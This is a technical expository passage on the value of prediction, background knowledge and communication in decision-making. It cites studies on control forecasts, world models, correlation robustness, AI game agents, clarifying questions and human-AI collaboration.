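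Earlier work in control theory proved upper limits on cost that depend on the size of the forecast errors. These limits must hold for the most harmful errors of a given size, so they may be far too pessimistic about ordinary ones. Prediction power instead assumes that the controller knows how forecasts and disturbances are related and makes the best possible use of the forecasts.

A real controller may save less than the full prediction power. Lin and colleagues tested a program that learns from experience how strongly to react to the latest forecast. Its savings approached the full prediction power when each forecast concerned the next disturbance. When the same forecasts arrived one step earlier, its savings stayed well below what was possible, because the best policy then also uses the previous forecast, while the program could react only to the newest.

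### How far ahead to forecast

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, studied how many steps of exact forecasts a controller needs in the same kind of system. They found that the benefit of each additional step shrinks exponentially.

In the simplest case, the state is a single number, $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, the cost is $x_t^2+u_t^2$, and the disturbances are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their formula then gives these average costs:

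| Disturbances known in advance | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 |
| 1 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.451 |
| All | 0.447 |

Forecasting one step ahead gives 85% of the possible benefit, and forecasting three steps ahead gives more than 99%. The controller will have many chances to prepare for a distant disturbance before it arrives, so knowing about it now hardly affects the current action. Systems that are slower to recover from a disturbance need longer forecasts.

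Yu and colleagues also compare the controller with one given every disturbance in advance. To keep its total extra cost over $T$ steps below a fixed limit, a controller needs a forecast whose length grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so doubling the length of the task adds a constant number of steps to the forecast. A standard method called *model predictive control* achieves this. At each step it plans as far as the forecast reaches and takes only the first action of that plan.

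Real forecasts usually get worse with distance. *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) derives a cutoff for systems with a single state variable. Let $F$ be the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step of normal control. The controller should use forecasts only as far ahead as their error limit, measured relative to the disturbances, stays below

$$\frac{1-|F|}{1+|F|}.$$

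In the example above, $F$ is 0.38, so the cutoff is 0.45. This rule minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case cost. A controller that knew how reliable each forecast was could give the distant forecasts little weight instead of discarding them. By Good's theorem, those forecasts couldn't then raise its expected cost.

Using forecasts could still take a lot of computation. In problems without this linear form, a planner may have to treat each possible forecast as part of the state. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* that the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of steps forecast.

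### Better prediction or more help

Public agencies often use predictions to decide whom to help. A 1993 US law, for instance, requires states to predict which unemployed people will still be out of work when their benefits run out, and to use the predictions when offering extra training. An agency with money to spare can spend it on improving its predictions or on helping more people.

Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares these options with the *prediction-access ratio*:

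$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{gain from helping slightly more people}}{\text{gain from slightly better prediction}}.$$

Suppose the agency can help a fraction $\alpha$ of the population and chooses the people it predicts will benefit most. If benefits follow a normal distribution and the predictor explains a share $\gamma^2$ of their variance, the ratio is roughly $\gamma/\alpha$.

For example, a school district might have tutors for 5% of its students and a predictor that explains 4% of the variance in how much tutoring helps. Then $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the ratio is 0.2/0.05 = 4. Tutoring 6% of students instead of 5% does about four times as much good as raising $\gamma$ from 0.20 to 0.21. Improving the predictor by that amount is the better use of money only if it costs less than a quarter as much as the extra tutors.

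Access does so well here because better prediction can only change which 5% of students get a tutor, while the students who just missed out would benefit nearly as much as many of those chosen.

If the benefit is all or nothing, such as finding a job, Perdomo's formula becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}{\alpha^{1/(1-\gamma^2)}},$$

which is about 22 for the same figures. Perdomo concludes that when help is scarce, even a weak predictor may be good enough, and the agency should spend on access.

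This conclusion depends on the help benefiting most people who might get it. Predictions are worth more for an invasive medical test, because they also identify patients whom the test would harm. The agency must also know what each option costs. Improving predictions about people usually requires collecting more data on them through surveys or tests, which costs money and intrudes on their privacy.

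*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) adapts the ratio to programs such as unemployment assistance that try to find the people in greatest need, who aren't always those who would benefit most. The paper assumes that offering help to someone who doesn't need it does no harm. A ratio below 1 means a small improvement in prediction finds more of the worst-off than a small increase in the number of people screened.

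To see when that happens, suppose an employment office can screen 10% of job seekers and wants to find the 10% with the worst prospects. If predictions and outcomes have a joint normal distribution, the gains are:

| Variance the predictor explains now | More of the worst-off found by screening another 1% of job seekers | More found by explaining another 1% of the variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
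| 1% | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | 0.8 |
| 25% | 2.2 points | 0.6 points | 3.7 |

If improving predictions costs the same as screening more people, an office whose predictions are little better than chance should therefore consider improving them first. Once the predictions are moderately good, it should screen more people.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Perdomo's agency offers one kind of help. If it had to choose between several kinds, an accurate prediction of who will do badly might not be enough to decide which to offer.

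Suppose that out of 100 students, 40 will pass an exam without help, 30 will fail unless they get glasses, and 30 will fail unless they get a tutor. The school can give each student glasses or a tutor, but not both. A practice exam shows exactly who will fail without help, while an eye test shows only who needs glasses.

| Measurement | Wrong predictions of who will fail without help | Students who pass after the best use of it |
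|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 70 |
| Practice exam | 0 | 70 |
| Eye test | 30 | 100 |

The practice exam predicts the outcome perfectly but is worth nothing, because a failing student is equally likely to need glasses or a tutor. Without the exam, the school could do just as well by giving everyone glasses. With the eye test, it can give glasses to the 30 students who need them and tutors to everyone else.

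*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) studies this problem for outcomes that depend on a combination of yes-or-no conditions, some of which an action can change. It proves that the best measurement for predicting the outcome is almost never the best one for improving it, whether one uses the measurement alone or with others. In the terms used for the driver, the unobserved state that matters is the reason for the failure, so a forecast of the failure itself predicts the wrong $Y$.

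Outcome predictions can still be useful despite this result. If glasses and tutors were scarce, the school could at least use the practice exam to identify the 40 students who needed neither.

### World models trained to predict

Many AI systems that control robots or play games contain a *world model*, a program that predicts the outcome of each possible series of actions. A planner compares the predictions and carries out the series that looks best. Developers usually train the model to minimize its prediction error and often use the same error to choose between models.

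Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this practice in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six describe distractions, such as a color and objects that move at random. The researchers added noise to the model's predictions of one group or the other. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent reached the goal 97% of the time using the model with errors about the distractions and 37% of the time using the other.

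Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, while error on the six relevant numbers had a correlation of −0.84. Small errors in a predicted position didn't matter as long as it still rounded to the right square, just as a small change in the chance of rain doesn't matter to the trader unless it crosses her threshold.

The point was easy to demonstrate in this test because the planner used only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the rest couldn't affect it. The researchers also knew in advance which numbers mattered, and the method didn't work well when they tried to estimate this from a learned model. Which numbers matter also depends on the task. In a second version, the color showed which of two goals was safe, so errors about it led to worse decisions.

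You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on how much a planner can lose through prediction errors. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of a plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ its predicted cost. If the planner picks $\hat u$ and the best plan is $u^*$, then

$$D(\hat u)-D(u^*) \le 2\max_u\big|\hat D(u)-D(u)\big|.$$

The chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's. If every prediction is within $g$ of the true cost, the chosen plan costs at most $g$ more than predicted, and the best plan costs at most $g$ less than predicted. The chosen plan therefore costs at most $2g$ more than the best one.

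The limit depends on the largest error over all the plans considered, but training reduces the average error on recorded data. Plans often lead to situations missing from that data, where a model with a tiny average error may be badly wrong. The planner makes this worse by searching for the plan with the best predicted outcome, which favors plans the model rates too highly.

In experiments by You and colleagues on a navigation task and an object-pushing task, prediction error on held-out data had almost no rank correlation with success (0.024). A measure of accuracy in the situations that the planner's own candidate plans led to had a correlation of 0.62. The experiments had only three training runs per combination of task and method, and choosing models by the second measure worked no better than choosing them by their success rate.

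Prediction error is sometimes a useful guide to how well an agent will plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose errors in predicting the next step differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better when the goal was near, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions when it was far away. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

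One reason for such failures is that a planner has to compare actions, and much of a model's error may be the same for all of them. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, compared the predicted and actual results of 300 action sequences from the same starting point. They divided the error into the error in the average result, which is common to all the sequences, and the error in how the sequences differ from one another. The common error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the error in the differences led to better choices than correcting only the common error, even though it left more total error.

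The error common to all the predicted results can still matter, because the planner scores each result by its squared distance from a goal, and shifting all the results together can change which one is closest. In a separate test with another model, correcting this common error worked better on two tasks.

The models in Min and colleagues' study predict their own internal summary of a scene, not the scene itself. In one extreme case, the researchers removed the part of the training that keeps the summaries of different scenes distinct. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but success also fell on every task. A model can predict its next summary perfectly if it summarizes every scene in the same way.

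It is less clear what developers should train for instead. In 72 training runs, Min and colleagues tried several objectives designed to improve predictions of how actions differ. Some succeeded, but when the researchers tested two of the objectives in planning, they couldn't confirm any improvement over ordinary training of the same length.

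## What background knowledge is worth

A world model is a form of background knowledge that represents how things depend on each other in general, so an agent can use it before observing anything about its particular situation. Xu's value of common sense measures what such knowledge is worth to an agent that must act without observing anything. This value was zero in the lane change, because the driver would have stayed in her lane with or without the knowledge.

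An engineer has two backup pumps. Each fails 10% of the time she needs it, and they always fail together. If she relies on them, she loses 20 if they fail and gains 1 otherwise. Not relying on them has a payoff of 0.

If she assumes that the failures are independent, she puts the chance of a double failure at 1%. Her expected loss from relying on the pumps is then 0.01 × 20 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.79, so she relies on them and expects to gain. The true chance is 10%, and her true expected loss is

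$$0.10 \times 20 - 0.90 \times 1 = 1.1.$$

An engineer who knows that the pumps fail together doesn't rely on them and has a risk of 0. Knowing about the dependence is therefore worth 1.1.

This value depends on the loss from a double failure. If the loss is below 9, both engineers rely on the pumps, and if it is above 99, neither does, so the knowledge is worth something only between those figures. Yet the state of one pump gives the same 0.47 bits of information about the other whatever the loss. The knowledge would also be worth nothing if the engineer could test one pump first. If that pump worked, she could rely on the pair, and if it failed, even a 10% chance of the other failing would be enough for her not to rely on them.

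### The price of correlations

Calculating the 1.1 requires knowing how the failures are connected. People often know only how frequently each event happens, because combinations of events are harder to record and estimate. For such cases, Herbert Scarf proposed in 1958 choosing the action with the lowest expected cost under the least favorable joint distribution that fits those frequencies.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, asked how much an agent risks by simply assuming independence instead. Let $g(u)$ be the expected cost of action $u$ under the least favorable joint distribution. Let $u_I$ be the best action if everything is independent, and $u_R$ the action that minimizes $g$. The 2012 version of the work, *Price of Correlations in Stochastic Optimization*, calls the possible loss the *price of correlations*. As a ratio, it is

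$$\frac{g(u_I)}{g(u_R)}.$$

Xu's value is a difference in risk under the true joint distribution. The price of correlations is a ratio that takes into account every joint distribution with the same marginals, so an agent can calculate it before learning anything about how the variables depend on each other. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using such ratios to decide whether that dependence is worth studying.

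A ratio is also meaningful only if costs have a natural zero. For the pumps, the ratio would be 1.1/0, which is undefined. If the engineer's fixed fee of 1 is added to both costs, the ratio is 2.1, and with a fee of 10 it is 1.11. Xu's difference is 1.1 in every case.

For some problems the ratio is always small. Suppose that each of 100 households in a village orders a delivery on 1% of days, and that a van makes one trip if anybody orders. If the orders are independent, the van goes out on 63% of days. In the worst case no two households ever order on the same day, so it goes out every day, or 1.58 times as often. Agrawal and colleagues call this ratio, for a fixed action, the *correlation gap*. They prove that it never exceeds $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, if the cost never falls when another customer joins and if each new customer adds no more to a large group's cost than to a smaller one's.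 (Mathematicians call such costs monotone and submodular.)

If the gap is at most $\kappa$ for every action, then so is the price of correlations. Writing $\mathbb{E}_I$ for the expected cost under independence,

$$g(u_I)\;\le\;\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_I[u_I]\;\le\;\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_I[u_R]\;\le\;\kappa\,g(u_R).$$

The middle step holds because $u_I$ is the best action under independence, and the last because the least favorable distribution is at least as bad as independence.

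The ratio can be very large when each new customer adds more to the cost than the one before. In an example from the 2009 paper, applied here to ten customers, each needs one unit of capacity half of the time. A supplier can buy up to nine units in advance for 1 each, or ten units for 12 in total. If it runs short, each missing unit costs 1,024. If the customers' needs are independent, all ten need capacity at once only one time in 1,024, so buying nine units has an expected cost of 9 + 1 = 10, which is less than the 12 for buying ten. But if all ten always need capacity at the same time, a supplier with nine units runs short half of the time, and its expected cost is 9 + 512 = 521. That is about 43 times the cost of buying ten units, and the ratio nearly doubles with each further customer.

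The pumps have the same structure, since harm occurs only if both fail. Backup systems are usually like this. An engineer who adds a backup is counting on the two parts not failing together, so she has more reason than most to check that assumption.

### Forecasting each quantity separately

An organization can assume that two quantities are independent without anyone deciding to. For example, a delivery company might train one program to forecast orders and another to forecast travel times, then give both forecasts to a planner. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) shows that this approach can fail even when each forecast is as accurate as possible.

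Suppose that the company has to choose between a depot downtown and one beside the freeway, and that half of all days are rainy:

| | Orders | Minutes per delivery from downtown | Minutes per delivery from the freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Rainy day | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 22 |

The two programs forecast the averages correctly. The planner multiplies them, gets 400 minutes of driving a day from downtown and 440 from the freeway, and picks downtown. But rain both increases orders and slows traffic, so the true average from downtown is (10 × 10 + 30 × 30)/2 = 500 minutes.

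If traffic were instead fastest on the busy days, the true figure for downtown would be 300. The planner's estimate of 400 would be just as far off, but the planner would still pick the right depot. Cameron and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they simulated a choice among 20 sites serving 20 customers. Forecasting demand and travel time separately led to worse choices as the positive correlation between them grew, while negative correlation made little difference.

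They also prove that separate forecasts are safe if the costs are linear in the forecast quantities, or if the planner multiplies two quantities that are independent given what the forecasters know. Otherwise there is no limit to how much worse the decision can be. In their proof, at least one of two quantities is always zero, so the true cost, which is their product, is always zero. But the planner multiplies their averages, which are both positive, and so overestimates the cost of the option and chooses a costlier one.

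One remedy is to train the forecasting program on the quality of the final decision instead of on forecast error. In the simulation, this did as well as the best possible choice at every level of correlation. Cameron and colleagues prove that it can fall short in other problems. They also found published systems for planning bus routes, ride sharing and car supply chains that multiply separate forecasts of demand and of cost or travel time. They couldn't obtain the raw data, so they couldn't measure how much this worsens those systems' decisions.

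### What Xu's definition leaves out

Statistical dependence is only part of what people usually mean by common sense. Even Xu's marginals-only agent knows how often each thing happens and how bad every outcome would be. Knowing that umbrellas keep off rain adds nothing to the measured value of common sense, because that knowledge is already in the table of losses.

Xu's value of common sense also leaves out knowledge of causes. The pumps might fail together because they share a faulty power supply, or because the first one sheds debris that jams the second. Both causes give the same joint distribution, so Xu's value is 1.1 in either case. But suppose the engineer can pay 0.5 to fix either the power supply or the first pump, and the right repair prevents all failures. If she knows the cause, she makes the right repair, relies on the pumps and comes out 0.5 ahead. If she thinks the two causes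 are equally likely and can't check the result, either repair leaves a 5% chance of a double failure. Relying on the pumps would then lose 0.05 on average, plus the 0.5 for the repair, so she does better to neither repair the pumps nor rely on them. Knowing the cause is therefore worth 0.5 to her.

One could fit this into Xu's framework by making the cause part of the unobserved state $Y$. Learning the cause would then count as prediction or communication but not as common sense, even though knowing that a shared power supply can stop both pumps is a good example of common sense.

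The definition also leaves out what people know about each other's knowledge. Ariel Rubinstein showed how much this can matter in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). In a version with simplified payoffs, two climbers would each gain 1 by crossing a glacier together in good conditions. Anyone who sets out alone, or in bad conditions, loses 2, and anyone who stays home gets 0. Conditions are good half the time, but only the first climber can see them. If they are good, her computer emails the second climber. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and a lost email ends the exchange. Each climber sees how many emails their own computer has sent.

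It seems that a few emails should be enough, but rational climbers never set out:

1. If conditions are bad, the first climber stays at home.
2. If the second climber gets no email, conditions are 99% likely to be bad, so he stays at home.
3. Suppose that the first climber's computer has sent one email and received no reply. Either her email got lost or the reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because there can be no reply to lose unless her email arrives. If her email got lost, the second climber stays at home. Setting out would therefore lose 2 with a probability just over 50% and gain at most 1 otherwise, so she stays at home.
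4. Suppose that the second climber's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more. His reply probably got lost, in which case the first climber is in the position just described and stays at home. So he does too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of emails, and the average exchange has 100. By then both climbers know conditions are good, both know the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels. Philosophers and economists call a fact that everybody knows *mutual knowledge*. It is *common knowledge* only if these levels of knowing go on forever. If good conditions were common knowledge whenever they occurred, the climbers could cross every time, provided each trusted the other to go, and that would be worth 0.5 to each.

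Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a real person would hold back after, say, 17 emails. The result shows what follows from perfect rationality, not how people will behave. But it reveals a gap in Xu's definition, which takes the probabilities of the other climber's decision as given. Here those probabilities depend on what each climber expects the other to expect.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found a related problem in language models that had to coordinate without having practiced together. In some games, adding meaningful labels made coordination harder, even though the models all understood the labels the same way. The labels gave them one more method for choosing an action, and they didn't consistently settle on the same method.

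### Taking people's background knowledge away

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure what background knowledge is worth to people. They built a game in which a player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then changed how things looked without changing how the game worked, and had 120 new people play each version:

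| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
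| All of this knowledge made useless | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did in the version with plain blocks. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random and many gave up, so the researchers raised the pay to keep them playing.

Dubey and colleagues checked whether the altered screens were harder to look at by running a learning program with no background knowledge on altered versions of a smaller game. The program took about as long on most of them as on the original, and about twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. On an early version of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million.

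By Xu's definitions, most of this would be the value of prediction rather than common sense, because the players could see the screen and used what they saw to work out what things would do. In ordinary life, the value of common sense probably comes largely from cases like this, where people apply what they know to what they see.

Misleading objects slowed people down more than plain blocks did. Xu's values of common sense and prediction can't be negative, but only because the knowledge they measure is true of the situation. People also rely on knowledge that was true in other situations. In another small game, 30 players saw a princess and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

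### AI agents in unfamiliar games

The programs that Dubey and colleagues tested had no background knowledge to start with, but many recent agents have some. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a pretrained model of images and text to choose which past experiences a learning agent should practice on. When the researchers made keys look like lava, or covered everything with abstract patterns, the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. They had changed only the images given to the pretrained model, so the agent did worse because the model's background knowledge no longer fit the game.

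The ARC Prize Foundation tried to make most background knowledge useless when it designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions or a stated goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, move and collide. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score compares how many actions an agent takes with how many people need on their first try.

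AI models caught up within six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 99.9% in September and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It achieved this score in a setup that preserved both its notes and its reasoning between moves. In a standard setup, which kept only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7%. The model described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar gap in December for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% in the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2%. Much of what these agents need is therefore knowledge they gain during the game and have to keep.

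The form of background knowledge also matters. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models write each game's rules as a computer program. The system checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to plan, and stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this system, compared with 58.7% in an ordinary coding setup with notes.

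Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

| Version of the system | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Rules written as prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking of the rules against past events | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The last change did the most damage. In one game the agent's theory was mostly right, but it wrongly believed that it could use refueling stations more than once. Without the check, it carried on for 42 actions after its first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

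These results don't show how much the models' earlier knowledge contributed, because none of the studies removed it the way Dubey and colleagues did with people. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) comes closer, with text games in which nonsense syllables replace the names of things. Meaningful names gave the models no reliable advantage, but the designers wrote the rules not to follow real-world associations, so a large monster might require a small weapon. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe, for instance as a game about numbers that add up to 15. Under the heavier disguises, the models seldom named the original game in summaries of their reasoning, yet they played about as well as before. They may have recognized the game without naming it, but if they didn't recognize it, having seen it before helped them little.

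## When communication is worth having

An agent can also learn what it doesn't know from somebody who does. In the lane change, a message from the hidden car is worth 0.04 to a driver who sees the truck and predicts correctly. No other message could be worth more to her, so an engineer can use this figure as a budget for the radio.

### The most a message can be worth

Let $M$ be any message, however vague or unreliable. After seeing $x$ and receiving $m$, the driver takes some action $\psi(x,m)$. Her loss can't be lower than the smallest possible loss in the state that actually holds:

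$$\ell\big(x,y,\psi(x,m)\big)\;\ge\;\min_u \ell(x,y,u).$$

The average of the right-hand side is $R_{\text{full}}$, the risk of Xu's fully informed agent. A message can therefore lower the driver's risk by at most the value of communication, $R_{\text{predict}}-R_{\text{full}}$.

Suppose that the radio reports the opposite of the hidden car's plan with probability $e$. When the truck brakes and the message is "keeping my lane", the driver moves left. She gains 1 on $0.04(1-e)$ of all occasions and loses 1 on $0.06e$ of them, so the message is worth $0.04-0.10e$. With an error rate of 10% it is worth 0.03. At 40% it is worth nothing, and she should go back to always staying in her lane.

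The limit assumes that the driver already predicts correctly. The perceiving driver, who ignores what the brake lights imply, has a risk of 0.02, and an accurate message would lower it to −0.04. The message is worth 0.06 to her because it also makes up for her failure to predict.

### Questions that take the user's time

An AI assistant that has to book a flight to London may not know the user's budget or whether the user minds a stopover. It can ask, but each question takes the user's time and effort. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the assistant ask only when the expected benefit outweighs that time and effort.

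Let $b$ be the assistant's beliefs about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ the expected utility of the best action under those beliefs. If a question $q$ might get the answer $a$, which would change the beliefs to $b_a$, and each question costs $c$, then

$$\text{net value}(q)=\sum_a p(a\mid q)\,V(b_a)\;-\;V(b)\;-\;c.$$

Apart from the penalty for asking, this is the expected value of sample information. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value. A language model supplies all the inputs. It proposes questions, estimates the probability of each possible wish, predicts how a user with that wish would answer, and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer.

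Dong and colleagues tested the method on choosing flights, shopping from incomplete requests, and a guessing game. In the game, the program earns 1 point for identifying one of 100 animals or 10 points for diagnosing one of 15 diseases. The total scores below are for ten animal games and one diagnosis using GPT-4.1, minus the points deducted for questions. Getting every answer right without asking any questions would score 20.

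| How the program decides when to stop asking | Score if a question costs 0.01 | Score if it costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The model stops when it feels ready | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Stops at 90% confidence | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Asks 10 questions | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Asks up to 20 about an animal, 10 about a disease | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Compares value with cost | 14.14 | 9.07 |

Weighing a question's estimated value against a penalty for asking it has an advantage over a confidence threshold because it accounts for the stakes. A confidence threshold, like entropy, treats a wrong animal and a wrong diagnosis as equally bad. In one diagnosis, the program was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, but that answer was wrong. Another question had an estimated value of 0.70 and a penalty of only 0.05, so the program kept going and correctly diagnosed constipation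 after 13 questions. In an animal game with the same penalty, it stopped after eight questions with 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. The 90% rule took 17 questions to reach the same guess.

In the flight task, the method asked an average of 1.5 questions and chose as well as a program that always asked four. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But their tables show an alternative doing better in at least five, three of them by a small margin.

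The method's most telling failure came with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, where it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, a program that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty can't do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high. In a separate check, the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

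### Summaries passed between language models

Many AI systems have a small language model condense long documents for a larger one, which then answers the user's question. If the answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which model to replace. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tries to judge the summaries separately by estimating the mutual information between a document and its summary.

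They start with $N$ documents and have the small model summarize each of them with a particular question in mind. For a summary $z$ of document $x$, they calculate

$$\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}p(z\mid x_l)}$$

and average this over many summaries. The ratio compares how likely a model would be to write this summary for its own document with how likely it would be to write it for a document picked at random. A summary so bland that it fits every document equally well scores zero. Because the smallest models sometimes gave nonsense a high probability, He and colleagues mostly took the probabilities from a somewhat larger model of another family.

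The estimate cannot exceed $\log N$, which is 4.3 bits for 20 documents, because it measures only how well the summary identifies its document. A summary of a medical record that gave only the patient's name could reach the maximum and still be useless to a doctor. In one collection of financial reports, the estimate stopped rising once the summarizing model had 3 billion parameters, so it couldn't show any further improvement.

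Within these limits, the estimate was a fairly good guide. On a collection of web pages, its correlation with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was −0.84, so it accounted for about 71% of the variation. Part of this correlation may reflect model size, because larger models tend to write summaries that score better on both measures. For questions about medical records, He and colleagues fitted curves in which errors fell as bits per word fragment rose.

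The study also shows that extra computing power helps more in the summarizer than in the model that reads the summaries. Replacing a summarizer of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion made answers about medical records 60% more accurate, and the summaries were less than a quarter as long. Enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12%.

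Answers about the medical records were 4 percentage points more accurate with the better summarizers than when GPT-4o worked without summaries. A summary adds no information to the document, so by Blackwell's theorem it can't be worth more than the document to an ideal reader. But GPT-4o isn't an ideal reader, and models like it are less accurate on long documents. The small model that wrote the summaries did work that the large one would have done badly, much as someone who decrypts a message makes it usable to others.

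### Partners who already know something

A message is worth less if it repeats what the receiver knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure what a message $M$ could add to a person's own judgment. They can't look inside the person's head, so they use the person's decisions $D$, reasoning that any information a person uses must affect what she decides. The complementary value of the message is

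$$R(D)-R(D,M),$$

where $R(D)$ is the lowest risk that an ideal agent could achieve by knowing only the person's decisions, and $R(D,M)$ the lowest it could achieve by knowing the message too.

Suppose it rains on half of all days and a person's guess about tomorrow is right 80% of the time. One program is also right 80% of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes as she does, so its complementary value is zero. Another program is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently of hers. When it agrees with her, they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, the chance of rain is 50%. If her forecast is scored by squared error, combining the two lowers her risk from 0.16 to 0.118. If she only has to guess whether it will rain and loses 1 for a wrong answer, the independent program also has no value, because a disagreement gives her no reason to change her guess.

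Guo and colleagues tested the measure by asking 421 people to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person saw six facts about each house, two of them labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. Everyone estimated 12 prices alone and then revised the estimates with help from one of two programs. One program used all six facts, with noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four facts that people could understand. The programs' average errors were almost the same, 14.3% and 14.5%, but the six-fact program had nearly twice the complementary value.

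On average, the six-fact program lowered people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the four-fact program by 5.96. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so knowing the complementary value hardly helped to predict which program people would benefit from. The difference became clear only when the screen highlighted the facts that gave the program information people lacked, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points respectively. For the six-fact program, an ordinary explanation of its prediction worked no better than no explanation. Complementary value measures what an ideal agent could gain from a message, and people may need help to get any of that gain.

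Guo and colleagues found a larger gap in existing data on detecting faked videos. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal agent could get from all the available information. People's judgments contained about 15% of that value when unaided, and only about 30% after people saw the AI's predictions.

### Helping people decide or deciding for them

If people waste much of what an AI tells them, letting the AI decide some cases itself may be better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studied this choice in a fact-checking experiment.

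Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements it gave a 70% chance of being true were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability on the screen. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they clearly knew or found out things that the AI didn't. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it blindly. The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, and tested them on new participants:

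| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of only three possible probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

When people decide every case, hearing from the AI raises their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. Once the AI decides the cases it is confident about, telling people its probability for the rest adds 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. In those remaining cases, the probability is always close to 50%, and hearing 40% or 60% doesn't change people's accuracy much. Replacing the exact probability with a three-level signal, such as a traffic light, did not measurably reduce accuracy.

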